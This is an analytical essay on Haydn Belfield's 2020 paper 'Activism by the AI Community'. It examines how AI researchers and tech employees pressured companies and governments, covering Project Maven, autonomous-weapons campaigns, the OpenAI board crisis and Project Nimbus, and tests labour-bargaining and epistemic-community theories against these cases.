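# Belfield's "Activism by the AI Community" and the influence of AI researchers over companies and states

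## What AI researchers and employees did from 2013 to 2019

Haydn Belfield's six-page paper *Activism by the AI Community* appeared in February 2020 in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Belfield tried to explain the campaigns that people working on artificial intelligence (AI) had aimed at their employers, colleagues and governments since 2013, and asked whether such campaigns would continue. He attributed their successes to the shared culture of the people involved and to a shortage of workers with their skills, and he left open whether either condition would last.

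Belfield was then at Cambridge University, where he had combined research with managing projects at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk since January 2017, according to the University of Oxford's page on him. His doctoral research at Oxford is on the history of arms control. Earlier he had been senior parliamentary researcher to a Labour member of the British shadow cabinet and the first development director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to his Centre for the Study of Existential Risk biography. He still gave Cambridge as his affiliation in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025), which he co-wrote with Velasco, Martinet and colleagues. By his own definition, he belonged to the community he wrote about. He disclosed that he was an associate fellow of one of the research centres he listed among the community's achievements.

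Belfield's definition of the AI community includes researchers, research engineers, university faculty, graduate students, NGO staff, campaigners and "some technology workers more generally", though he concentrates on corporate and academic laboratories in the United States and Europe. His definition of activism covers framing an issue and getting it onto an agenda, setting standards, talking privately to decision-makers, campaigning in the press and on social media, founding new fields and organisations, answering government inquiries, and the traditional labour tactics of boycotts and strikes.

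A professor who answers a government consultation and a contractor who walks out of a Google office are thus both activists, and may both belong to the same community. Such broad definitions let Belfield treat many scattered events together, but they also make success easier to find. Founding a research centre, for example, seldom requires anyone to back down, so it is little evidence of whether researchers can influence an employer or government that resists them. The cases below differ a good deal on that point.

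### Autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack human targets without a person deciding each attack. In early 2013 a coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to press for an international ban. Late that year the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty, agreed to start considering the subject. They had earlier discussed landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers there. AI researchers joined the campaign, and some talked to diplomats at the CCW. The campaign also released a widely watched video, *Slaughterbots*. By the time Belfield wrote, 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed a July 2015 open letter. Another open letter went to the CCW in 2017, when a Group of Governmental Experts replaced its Meeting of Experts.

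Belfield credits the community with "key roles" in persuading arms-control organisations to adopt the issue and in starting the UN process. But governments had agreed to discuss the weapons more than a year before the 2015 letter, so its many signatures may have helped keep the subject under discussion but could not have put it on the agenda. Belfield acknowledges that the campaign had not won the ban it sought.

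Researchers also put pressure on other researchers. In April 2018, 50 of them announced a boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading South Korean university. They suspected that one of its centres was working on autonomous weapons with Hanwha Systems, an arms company, and they refused to collaborate with any part of the university. KAIST soon "clarified", in Belfield's word, that it would not work on such weapons. It is unclear from this whether the university gave up a plan or denied having had one, but the boycotters obtained a public commitment either way.

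### Ethics and safety

Belfield's cases on ethics and safety centre on two conferences. The Puerto Rico Conference of January 2015 led to an open letter in favour of safe and beneficial AI, with a research agenda attached. More than 8,000 people signed the letter. The Asilomar Conference of January 2017 produced the Asilomar AI Principles, which several thousand AI researchers signed. Other groups then issued more than a dozen sets of principles of their own.

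Over the same years a crop of new bodies appeared:

| Founded | Body |
|---|---|
| December 2014 | Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning |
| December 2015 | OpenAI |
| August 2016 | Centre for Human-Compatible AI |
| September 2016 | Partnership on AI |
| October 2016 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence |
| November 2016 | Algorithmic Justice League |
| October 2017 | DeepMind Ethics and Society |
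| November 2017 | AI Now Institute |
| November 2017 | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (UK government) |

The Partnership on AI, which Belfield singles out, brought together more than 90 companies and non-profit organisations to recommend good practices. The table shows that the field grew, but it is poor evidence that AI researchers and employees put pressure on companies or states. The group on fairness and transparency predates the Puerto Rico meeting, so the meeting cannot have produced it. DeepMind Ethics and Society was a unit inside a company. OpenAI began as a non-profit and had already become, according to Belfield's footnote, "a company with a non-profit mission".

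The community's influence on governments is easier to trace. Its members contributed to over 30 national and international AI strategies, and the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people from universities, civil society and industry, wrote ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. Belfield reported in 2020 that Commissioner Margrethe Vestager had strongly indicated that European regulation would build on this work. The Commission proposed an Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2021, and Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021), in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, place the guidelines among the documents that led up to it. However, these experts were advising a government that wanted advice, and a company that has already signed a contract is harder to influence.

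### Project Maven

The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven, formally the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, in April 2017. The department's drones were recording more video each day than analysts could watch. Maven's software was meant to do the initial review for them, detecting vehicles and other objects in as many as 38 categories. It also let the department track individuals as they came and went from different places. The military was reportedly using it against the Islamic State by December 2017.

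Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, published on the technology site Gizmodo, made Google's part in Maven public. They reported that Google was supplying programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified images. A company spokesperson told them that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". Conger and Cameron gave no value for the contract, and the Pentagon declined to discuss its details or say whether Google was its only commercial partner. Google and the Pentagon were also linked through Eric Schmidt, who had stepped down the month before as executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. He chaired the Defense Innovation Board, whose members advised on Maven.

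In the week before Gizmodo reported on the project on 6 March 2018, someone shared information about it on an internal Google mailing list. Anonymous sources told Gizmodo that some employees were outraged that the company would help with drone surveillance, while others thought the project raised ethical questions about machine learning that needed an answer. Google confirmed its involvement to Fortune the day Gizmodo's report came out, as Vanian (2018) reported in *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*.

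A letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then circulated within the company and had more than 3,100 signatures by early April, according to The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. Newser's *3K Google Workers Sign Letter to CEO Over Pentagon Work* (2018) put that at just under 5% of the workforce. The Times reporters pointed out that software of this kind could also improve the targeting of drone strikes. South Asia Citizens Wire's *We believe that Google should not be in the business of war* (2018) reprinted the employees' demands that Google cancel the project immediately and that it draft, publicise and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

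The employees' case was partly commercial. In a passage in Engadget's *Google employees petition CEO to drop out of Pentagon AI project*, they responded to the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were also participating by saying that this made the work no less risky for Google, given its history, its motto ("Don't Be Evil") and its reach into billions of lives. They wrote that Google was already struggling to keep the public's trust. The company replied that employees who engage with its work are an important part of its culture.

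Belfield puts the number of signatures at 3,000. Later accounts give higher numbers. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) reports over 4,000 signatures and several resignations, and a CNN report that Best Practice AI quotes mentions 4,000 signatures and about a dozen resignations in protest. The numbers probably differ because the letter was still circulating when the Times counted.

In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019, and it published a set of AI Principles. This only partly met the demands in the letter. The employees had asked Google to cancel the contract immediately, but it ran for another nine months. They had also asked Google to renounce warfare technology permanently. Cihon, Schuett and Baum instead describe the principles as a guide to Google's future work on defence and intelligence projects, which implies that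 Google expected to have such projects.

Cihon, Schuett and Baum attribute the outcome to how workers, journalists and managers influenced one another. Someone with access to a controversial project leaks it to the press (they think it likely that the sources were Google workers, though Gizmodo did not say so). Publication alerts people outside the company and makes it less risky for colleagues to speak about the project, since they are no longer the ones exposing it. An open letter turns their separate concerns into a specific request. Managers, who alone can end a contract, then have to answer both staff and the public. On this account, neither the leak nor the letter would have had as much effect alone.

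The timing supports the view that employees influenced Google. The company withdrew about three months after the project was exposed, and it produced roughly the kind of policy document the employees had wanted. But the press criticism and the staff protest came at the same time, so the episode can't show what the employees' letter would have achieved without the press. Cihon, Schuett and Baum acknowledge that media reports were essential to their paper, and their account includes no record of what Google's managers considered before deciding. The protest seems to have contributed to the decision, but it is very hard to say how much.

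The protest did not stop Maven. According to the headline of a 2021 Forbes article cited in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), Amazon and Microsoft won $50 million in Maven contracts "after Google quit". Their involvement may not have been new, since the Google employees had described both companies as participants while Google was still in the project. Belfield judged that the community had "temporarily paused, and perhaps lastingly complicated" relations between the US military and American technology firms, most importantly Google. That was a reasonable judgment about Google in 2020, but the effect on the Pentagon was that it bought from other suppliers. Google did not stay away from military work permanently. In April 2026, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon AI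 deals*, its staff were again petitioning Pichai about such work.

### Other protests at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce

In October 2018 Google also dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract. Belfield lists this immediately after Maven, and the Maven protest may well have made the bid less attractive. Google also had a possible business reason to withdraw, since Conger and Cameron had noted in March that Amazon and Microsoft sold cloud services designed for information classified as secret and Google did not.

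By then, Google employees were protesting against another project. In August The Intercept, an online news outlet, had revealed Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, again relying on an anonymous source who appears to have worked at Google. Cihon, Schuett and Baum report that more than 1,000 employees signed a letter against the project and that management later ended it. In an email that Belfield quotes, two of the organisers called fighting one dubious project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

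The largest action of the period was a walkout over Google's handling of sexual harassment, not over AI. In November 2018, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out for a day after The New York Times reported that the company had made large payments to senior executives who left following credible accusations. Belfield, citing an article the organisers wrote a year later, writes that the walkout contributed to the end of forced arbitration, which had kept employees' complaints out of court, for full-time staff. According to Cihon, Schuett and Baum, the organisers counted some of their demands as met and others not. The walkout is good evidence that technology workers could act together in very large numbers, but weaker evidence that AI specialists had any special power, since they can have been only a fraction of the 20,000.

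Other companies conceded less. In June 2018, while the Trump administration was separating migrant families at the border, employees at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce published open letters opposing their companies' business with US immigration and border agencies. Belfield counts these among the disputes with no clear result. Microsoft employees also asked the company to drop its bid for JEDI. It continued, and its president, Brad Smith, responded by explaining its policy on military contracts. Hundreds of Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement, and about 6,000 signed a letter against the use of AI in oil extraction, with a shareholder resolution to the same effect. Amazon met neither demand. It stopped selling facial recognition to the police in 2020, but that was two years after employees had asked, amid nationwide protests over the killing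 of George Floyd and shortly after IBM had done the same.

The number of signatures does not explain which protests succeeded. About 6,000 people signed at Amazon and got nothing, while Google ended Dragonfly after little more than 1,000 signed, though the contrast is weaker than it looks because Amazon had several times as many employees. The exposure of secrets may matter more. The protests over Maven, Dragonfly and harassment all followed press reports of things Google had kept from most of its staff, and Cihon, Schuett and Baum describe no such exposure prompting the letters at Microsoft and Amazon. But all three protests took place at Google in a single year, so it is hard to tell whether the exposure or something else about Google made the difference.

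## The 2020 paper: expert standing and bargaining power

Belfield used two general theories, one about experts who persuade governments and one about workers who bargain with employers, and did not try to explain why Google gave way to its staff and Amazon did not. Each theory has five conditions for success. He judged whether the AI community met them in 2020 and whether it would continue to. In an appendix he added a third theory, about actors who can block a change by withholding their agreement.

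### Experts who persuade governments

Belfield took his definition of an epistemic community from the political scientist Peter Haas, who in 1992 described one as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and "an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge" about it. Its members must also share values and beliefs about cause and effect, agree on what counts as good evidence, and want the same policy. Researchers who agree about how neural networks behave but disagree about whether to use them in armed drones are therefore not an epistemic community on military AI.

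Belfield's precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. He cites Emanuel Adler's 1992 article *The emergence of cooperation*, about the scientists and strategists behind the treaty. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the article credits them with a key role in creating the ideas that led to nuclear arms control agreements. On that account, they had influence because officials took up their ideas, not because they refused to build anything.

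Such communities do not always get their way. Belfield used a 2013 article by Mai'a Cross for the conditions that make them more persuasive.

| Cross's condition | Belfield's verdict in 2020 | His forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and politically prominent | Met: AI's effects were new and complex, and politicians had begun to care about them | Both would last, though the sense of crisis might fade |
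| The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them | Met: they reached senior people in companies and governments, and anticipated what national delegations wanted in the talks on autonomous weapons | Access would continue; he left open whether they would keep anticipating others |
| The policy field is coherent: it concerns technical systems, respected data exist, and the experts' aims fit those of existing institutions | Met: researchers had measured bias and error rates in machine-learning systems | Data would improve, except on the humanitarian effects of autonomous weapons, where there would be none until armies used them |
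| The experts act at an early or technocratic stage | Met: in 2015 they helped set the terms of debate on safe and beneficial AI | Harder, as the terms became fixed and the subject more political, though new capabilities would keep raising new problems |
| The experts are credible, and more united and certain than their rivals | Met in some respects: they had high professional status and seemed more united than those who saw no problem | Credibility would last; unity was uncertain, above all on military work |

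Belfield thought the community's opportunity for influence might be shrinking but was unlikely to disappear. He based his conclusions on published accounts and on anonymous interviews with activists and diplomats. He did not measure how united the community or its opponents were, although the last condition depends on comparing the two.

He also tested only part of the condition on policy coherence. He pointed to the technical subject matter and the data on bias, but did not ask whether the researchers' aims fitted those of the institutions they hoped to persuade. A regulator worried about discrimination may well share their aims, but a defence ministry that wants faster weapons probably does not. Two of the conditions also conflict in the case of autonomous weapons, because data on the harm these weapons do will exist only after armies have deployed them, when the early stage of policymaking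 will be over.

Belfield answered critics on one point, the AI community's unity on military AI. Maas (2019) argued in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* that organised epistemic communities can help bring about arms control. Belfield cites the paper for a narrower doubt about whether the experts on military AI were yet coherent enough to do what the missile-treaty experts had done.

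Payne's 2018 article *Artificial Intelligence*, which compares AI with nuclear weapons, was more pessimistic. AI methods are general, so the same research serves civilian and military purposes, and AI researchers are "physically fragmented". Payne therefore thought it untenable for them to keep their work away from armies. The nuclear precedent was also discouraging, because although some theorists campaigned against the bomb, only engineering problems remained once physicists had shown that it worked, and enough engineers were willing to solve them.

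Belfield conceded that the community had won no ban and had not stopped military research. He replied that it had put autonomous weapons firmly on the international agenda, that the campaign's prospects resembled those of the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions at similar stages, and that the community also had aims outside military AI. Both earlier campaigns ended in treaties, so the comparison is encouraging if it holds, but he gave no dates or milestones to support it. He also did not answer Payne's point about general methods. Even if every researcher refused to work on weapons, armies could still use techniques from the papers researchers publish.

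Among the earlier cases, the European Commission's expert group, which gave its advice before a law was proposed, met nearly all five conditions. Google's work on Project Maven met few, because the Pentagon had already chosen its policy and its supplier, and nobody had asked the employees for advice. Any influence they had came from something other than their standing as experts, and Belfield looked for its source in their value to the company.

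### Workers who bargain with employers

Belfield opens the paper with a remark by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of DeepMind, that the best thing AI researchers can do is "vote with their feet", since there are too few of them to go around. The economist Albert Hirschman called this *exit*, leaving an organisation because you object to what it does, and distinguished it from *voice*, trying to change the organisation from inside. Richard Freeman and James Medoff applied the distinction to trade unions in 1984, arguing that a union lets workers press a complaint together when they might otherwise quit. Workers can also press complaints about matters other than pay, and Belfield notes that employee groups in highly educated workforces had largely driven American companies to take public positions on LGBT rights.

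Voice and exit worked together in the protests over AI. Managers have more reason to heed a petition, which is a form of voice, if its signers could easily leave for jobs elsewhere.

Belfield took the definition of bargaining power from *The Relative Bargaining Power of Employers and Unions*, a 2010 comparison of American and Japanese labour law by Dau-Schmidt and Ellis. Each side's power depends on how much it can make the other lose if they fail to agree, and on how much it would lose itself. A strike costs the employer sales and the strikers wages, and the side that can better bear its losses tends to get better terms. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis list five economic factors that affect this balance. Belfield judged that four favour AI employees and one works against them.

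A manufacturer can prepare for a strike by stockpiling its product, but the owner of an online service cannot, because the service needs continual maintenance. Belfield added that most large technology companies sell to the public and are sensitive to its opinion. He contrasted Google with Palantir, a data-analysis company that relies on large clients and has less to fear from angry consumers. He expected little change in these conditions.

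The nature of the work also gave employees bargaining power. AI laboratories could not wait out a dispute by relying on unskilled replacements, or on a few managers and employees who kept working. Belfield expected this advantage to last unless companies moved from research to routine implementation, which requires less skill. He did not consider that AI systems might do some of the research, as they were doing by 2026.

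Dau-Schmidt and Ellis use "general economic conditions" to mean the demand for the employer's product and the supply of replacement workers. Belfield concentrated on the supply of workers. He quoted a 2018 New York Times report that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year in salary and stock, and that top names earned millions. He inferred that supply was not meeting demand. Estimates of the talent pool ranged from 22,400–36,500, in a 2019 report from the company Element AI, to 300,000, in a 2017 paper from the Tencent Research Institute. The highest figure is about 13 times the lowest, so the two organisations presumably counted different people. An employee's bargaining power depends on how many people could do that employee's particular job and would agree to take it, which neither total measures.

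Belfield expected the supply of AI workers to grow. The British government was funding 1,000 PhDs, American universities were enrolling more computing students at every level, and online courses were training others. Some of the increase would come slowly, because a doctorate in machine learning took about four years in the UK and six in the US. More workers would weaken each worker's bargaining position if demand stayed the same, but he thought demand might grow as fast or faster.

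The last favourable factor was commitment to collective action. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis judge this by whether employees will cross the picket line. Belfield relied instead on several well-publicised resignations and what he called a small-scale survey, in which 16% of AI workers had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

The 16% is uncertain because it probably comes from a small number of people. *People, Power and Technology* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019) reports the survey, which the polling company Ipsos MORI ran online among 1,010 British technology workers. Of those in AI, 59% had seen their employer make a decision about a technology that they felt could harm people or society, and 27% of that group had left as a result, which works out to 16% of the AI workers. Miller and Coldicutt do not state how many respondents worked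 in AI, but only 53 people in the entire sample had left a job for this reason. Even if all 53 had worked in AI, the AI group could not have been much larger than 330, and it was probably far smaller. If it had 100 people, the 16% would represent 16 people, and the margin of error would run from about 9% to 23%.

Other answers in the survey suggest less conflict and less solidarity than the 16% figure does. Among AI workers who reported a concern, 93% said it had been resolved satisfactorily. 15% of AI workers named a lack of interest, their own or their colleagues', as the greatest barrier to thinking about a technology's consequences, compared with 8% of technology workers overall. People who resign one at a time are not acting collectively, either. The threat of resignation may strengthen a petition, but each departure leaves fewer critics inside to sign the next one.

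### Why Belfield scored the structure of bargaining against employees

Dau-Schmidt and Ellis use "structure of bargaining" to mean the relative size of the union and the employer. The larger side can outlast the smaller one in a strike. Most technology workers had no union, so they faced some of the world's largest companies without a strike fund or an organisation that could negotiate for them. Belfield accepted that many had savings and could find similar jobs, but he did not think this made up for the lack of unions.

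Belfield also listed non-disclosure agreements as a weakness in AI workers' bargaining position. These agreements limit what employees can reveal in public, even after they leave. This is a serious handicap for workers whose most effective tactic is publicity, because they can't turn customers against a project without describing it.

Belfield expected these disadvantages to persist, though offers of money or legal help from groups such as the Tech Workers Coalition might reduce them slightly. He also noted that several centre-left politicians wanted to strengthen unions. Some Google workers formed the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021, according to Tech Policy Press' *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*.

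American labour law puts employees in a weaker position than Belfield described. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis explain that employers may permanently replace workers who strike over economic demands, and may fire those who stage slow-downs or partial stoppages. The main labour statute does not protect supervisors, and the courts have excluded managerial staff too. A senior researcher who runs a team may therefore have little legal protection, even though a laboratory would struggle to replace them.

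### A worked illustration

Dau-Schmidt and Ellis call economists' models of bargaining "mere caricatures" and note that almost all of them deal only with wages. That focus matters here because an employer and a union can compromise on a pay rise much more easily than on whether to sell software for drones.

The following illustration is not in Belfield's paper. Suppose that managers care only about money and must either keep a contract or drop it. They drop it when

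expected departures × cost of replacing each person > value of the contract.

Suppose too that 3,000 employees sign a letter, that each has a 2% chance of leaving if managers ignore it, and that each departure costs the company $500,000. The company should then expect to lose 60 people, at a cost of $30 million. That would be enough to make it give up a $15 million contract but not a $200 million one. For it to give up the larger contract, it would have to expect more than 400 departures, which means each signatory's chance of leaving would have to be above 13%.

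If replacing each person costs only $100,000, the same 60 departures cost $6 million, and the company keeps the contract in both cases. Even $100,000 may be too high for ordinary staff. Miller and Coldicutt put the cost of losing a British technology worker at £30,000, so 60 departures would cost £1.8 million. The financial pressure from a protest by thousands of employees may therefore depend on the few hundred who are hardest to replace.

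Real managers would count the profit on a contract rather than its full price, and would add the business it might lead to. They would also weigh bad publicity, which may cost more than the resignations. The calculation still shows why scarcity is so important to Belfield's argument. When workers are scarce, each one costs more to replace and is more willing to leave, since other companies are hiring.

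A theory of wage bargaining does not fully apply to ethical disputes. Strong demand for an employer's product helps workers in a pay dispute, because a stoppage loses more sales. But when workers object to the product itself, strong demand gives managers more reason to resist, because they would give up more by conceding. AI employees could therefore remain as scarce as they were in 2018 and still lose influence if military contracts grew large enough.

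### Employees as veto players

In the appendix, Belfield treats employees as veto players, the political scientist George Tsebelis's term for people or groups whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Groups agree by majority. Belfield saw employees, managers and the government as the three veto players in the American debate over military AI. By his account, few American AI organisations were developing autonomous weapons for the government in 2020. The government and some managers wanted to change that, but a significant group of employees did not.

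Tsebelis argued that change is harder when there are more veto players, when they are further apart, and when each is more united internally. Belfield thought there were not particularly many in this case, though managers and officials seemed not to have expected employees to be a third. The three were far apart, and he judged the employees fairly united. He expected the situation to continue broadly as it was, but thought the ethical principles the Department of Defense was then considering might bring Silicon Valley and the Pentagon closer together.

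The weakness in this argument is that managers can often give the work to colleagues who do not object, or hire people who don't. If that fails, the government can go to another company. Employees can block a project only if their managers cannot replace them and the government cannot replace their firm. On Project Maven, Google's staff may have met the first condition but not the second, since Amazon and Microsoft won contracts after Google left. Employees at every capable supplier would have had to refuse the work in order to stop the project.

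Google's employees also probably did not withhold their agreement in Tsebelis's sense. Belfield wrote that "many, perhaps most" employees opposed such work, but he cited no poll, and the early signatories of the Maven letter made up less than 5% of Google's workforce. A minority that size can have bargaining power, but it does not have a veto under majority rule.

The Maven dispute does fit the theory in one respect. Veto players can preserve an existing arrangement but cannot impose a new one. Google's employees failed to get the current contract cancelled, but the company declined to sign another. By the same reasoning, employees are in a weaker position once a company has long-term military commitments, because they then object to the status quo.

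### Talent, unity and what would count against the paper

Belfield left two questions for further research: whether the supply of AI talent would catch up with demand, and whether the community would stay united. He attributed its unity to a shared culture of attending the same conferences and publishing work that anyone could read for free. Members had boycotted a closed-access journal together and successfully campaigned to rename NeurIPS, a leading conference. Newcomers who had not spent years at the same small conferences might feel less attached to this culture, so growth could make employees both easier to replace and harder to organise. University courses in AI ethics might have the opposite effect. The job market has since become less comfortable for technology workers in general. A comment in Tech Policy Press describes them as feeling much more precarious than five or ten years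 earlier, after rolling layoffs that began in late 2022.

Belfield's forecasts are so cautious that events cannot easily refute them. He used ten factors and gave them no weights, so a defender could blame any failed protest on a larger talent pool or a divided staff. Before the outcome was known, a fair test would measure scarcity by pay and the time it takes to fill vacancies, and unity by staff polls. It would count against him if scarce, united specialists kept losing disputes over contracts worth less than the cost of replacing them. It would also count against him if protests succeeded just as often after specialists had become easy to replace, or if staff with common skills won as often as AI researchers did. Either of these last two results would make publicity a better explanation than scarcity. The 2018 cases already give some reason to suspect this, because Google, Microsoft and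 Amazon were hiring in the same tight market for AI specialists, yet their employees got very different results.

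## Replies to the paper and evidence from 2020 to 2025

Few people replied to Belfield's paper directly. The two main complaints were that Belfield did not ask what AI workers would use their influence for, and that the paper could not explain why some of their campaigns succeeded and others failed.

### The Effective Altruism Forum

The paper prompted hardly any debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, although many of the forum's readers fund or carry out research on risks from AI. The main response was one paragraph in a review of the year's AI safety research, posted in December 2020 to help donors choose between organisations. The reviewer thought Belfield was basically right that AI workers would keep significant power, and saw persuading them as the main route to success, but noted that the paper does not discuss how to get them to care about the right things.

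Belfield's conditions for success don't depend on what workers demand, so scarce and united workers could use the same power to speed up a dangerous project. This is a large gap for anyone who hopes activism will make AI safer. In an answer on the forum about what people had achieved in reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse), Belfield cited the paper as evidence of progress and quoted its list of conferences, open letters and new research groups. He argued that the field of AI ethics and safety would have been much smaller and less influential without such work. He may well be right, but the field's size is only indirect evidence that the risk has fallen.

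A livelier discussion followed Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022), a post about experts who joined arms races that turned out not to exist. Scientists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared a German one, but Germany decided in 1942 against a full-scale programme. In the late 1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, worked urgently to counter a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles, but in 1961 American intelligence found that the Soviet Union had only four such missiles. Belfield concluded that scientists should not give up their power easily, since governments could not have run either programme without them.

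One commenter objected that the atomic scientists had used their power very effectively, but for a mistaken goal. Belfield replied that scientists can refuse to campaign for a race, and can leave once they learn that there isn't one. He referred readers to his 2020 paper on the threat of exit and gave the example of Joseph Rotblat, who resigned from the Manhattan Project after learning in late 1944 that there was no German bomb programme to deter. Rotblat was the only scientist to do so, and officials threatened him with deportation to stop him telling colleagues why. Another commenter pointed out that the other scientists at Los Alamos had the same information and stayed. In 1949 Oppenheimer, Fermi and Bethe opposed building the thermonuclear bomb, but they kept working for the programme after the government overruled them.

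These examples count against Belfield's theory at least as much as they illustrate it. The physicists had great prestige and were probably harder to replace than anyone at Google, yet almost none of them left. People who are scarce have the means to resist, but they must also be willing to stop, which is difficult in the middle of a project they have spent years on. The one physicist who did leave had to go quietly, so his exit didn't encourage the others.

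### Whether engineers should decide

A different objection is that employees have no democratic mandate to decide defence policy. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, made this argument in a 2020 letter to investors. He wrote that society had already entrusted a small group of engineers with building its software, and questioned whether it should also entrust them with its most important moral questions. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had taken a similar position in February 2019, after employees protested against a contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets. He said Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. Both men's companies sold technology to armed forces, so they had an interest in making the argument. It is still a serious argument, because voters can't remove a software company's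 staff the way they can remove a government.

The usual reply to the objection from democracy is that refusing to work is not governing. An engineer who won't write targeting software has not made a law, and the government can hire someone else, as the Pentagon did on Project Maven. This reply is convincing when one person refuses, but less so when those refusing are very hard to replace. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes nine influential Google engineers who refused to build an "air gap", a physical separation between machines holding government data and all others. Google needed it to compete for secure government contracts. The nine withheld only their own labour, but this put the company's military business at risk. The objection is therefore strongest when workers are very hard to replace, which is also when Belfield's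 theory works best.

However, winning an election does not settle every such dispute. During his 2016 campaign, Donald Trump said he would "certainly implement" a database of Muslims in the United States. After he won, 2,843 technology workers pledged not to help build databases that singled people out by religion or national origin. Facebook, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others then made similar commitments, and the administration did not pursue the policy. Boag and colleagues count this as a success for the workers. It is hard to know whether the administration would otherwise have built the database, but few people would say the engineers had a democratic duty to help.

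Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, identify three grounds on which workers claim a say over AI systems: being subject to them, having a claim to control the product of their labour, and knowing the systems from working closely with them. A claim over one's own labour supports a right to refuse work, and close knowledge of a system gives officials good reason to listen, but neither gives engineers authority to set defence policy for everyone else. The democratic objection is much weaker against protests like the one over Google's censored Chinese search engine, since no American voter had asked for that search engine.

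### How united AI researchers are

Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, supplied some of the evidence on cohesion that Belfield's paper lacked. In autumn 2019 they surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed AI researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were much less opposed to their working on other military applications, particularly logistics. They also had little trust in national militaries to develop AI in the public interest.

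In 2020, Aiken, Kagan and Page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a survey of 160 AI professionals in American industry about working on projects funded by the Department of Defense. Most were positive or neutral, and respondents were more willing to work on projects with humanitarian uses. These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found the strongest opposition to one kind of weapon, because the CSET survey asked about a department that buys products as different as payroll software and missiles.

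Only about one in six of the researchers Zhang and colleagues invited took part in their survey, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. The CSET sample was small, and both surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which may have changed opinions about military work. Even so, they suggest that the AI community was united on a narrower question than Belfield supposed. A company could lose most of its researchers' support by building an autonomous weapon, but very little by selling the same army a system for routing supplies. Project Maven fell between these two cases.

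In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield claims that researchers' opposition "has meaningfully slowed the USA's drive" towards autonomous weapons, and cites the survey by Zhang and colleagues. But that survey measured researchers' opinions, so it could not show that their opposition slowed the Pentagon.

Grace and colleagues (2024) ran a newer and much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covered safety rather than military work. The 2,778 respondents, who had all published at leading AI venues, broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority, but they disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity. Most researchers would therefore probably support a petition for more safety research, but they would be divided over one asking a laboratory to slow down.

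### Three tests of bargaining power

The clearest victory for AI employees in these years came at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had promised every employee a job. Altman returned less than a week after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

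This is very close to the threat that Belfield described. Over 90% of a highly skilled workforce could leave together for a single willing employer, and the board could not have replaced them. But the staff were not trying to stop a harmful project. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which the crisis put at risk. The directors they forced out had a formal duty to put the company's mission ahead of its profits. The episode supports the forum reviewer's complaint that employees can have enormous power and use it against the people appointed to oversee their company.

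By contrast, Google employees failed in April 2024 to make the company withdraw from Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supplied cloud computing to the Israeli government. On 16 April employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and more the following week, for a total of about 50 by the organisers' count.

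Google's parent company had about 180,000 employees at the time, so the people dismissed made up less than 0.03% of its workforce. Even at $500,000 each, the higher figure in the earlier illustration, replacing them would cost $25 million, or about 2% of the contract's full value. Google was evidently not worried about losing them, since it chose to dismiss them.

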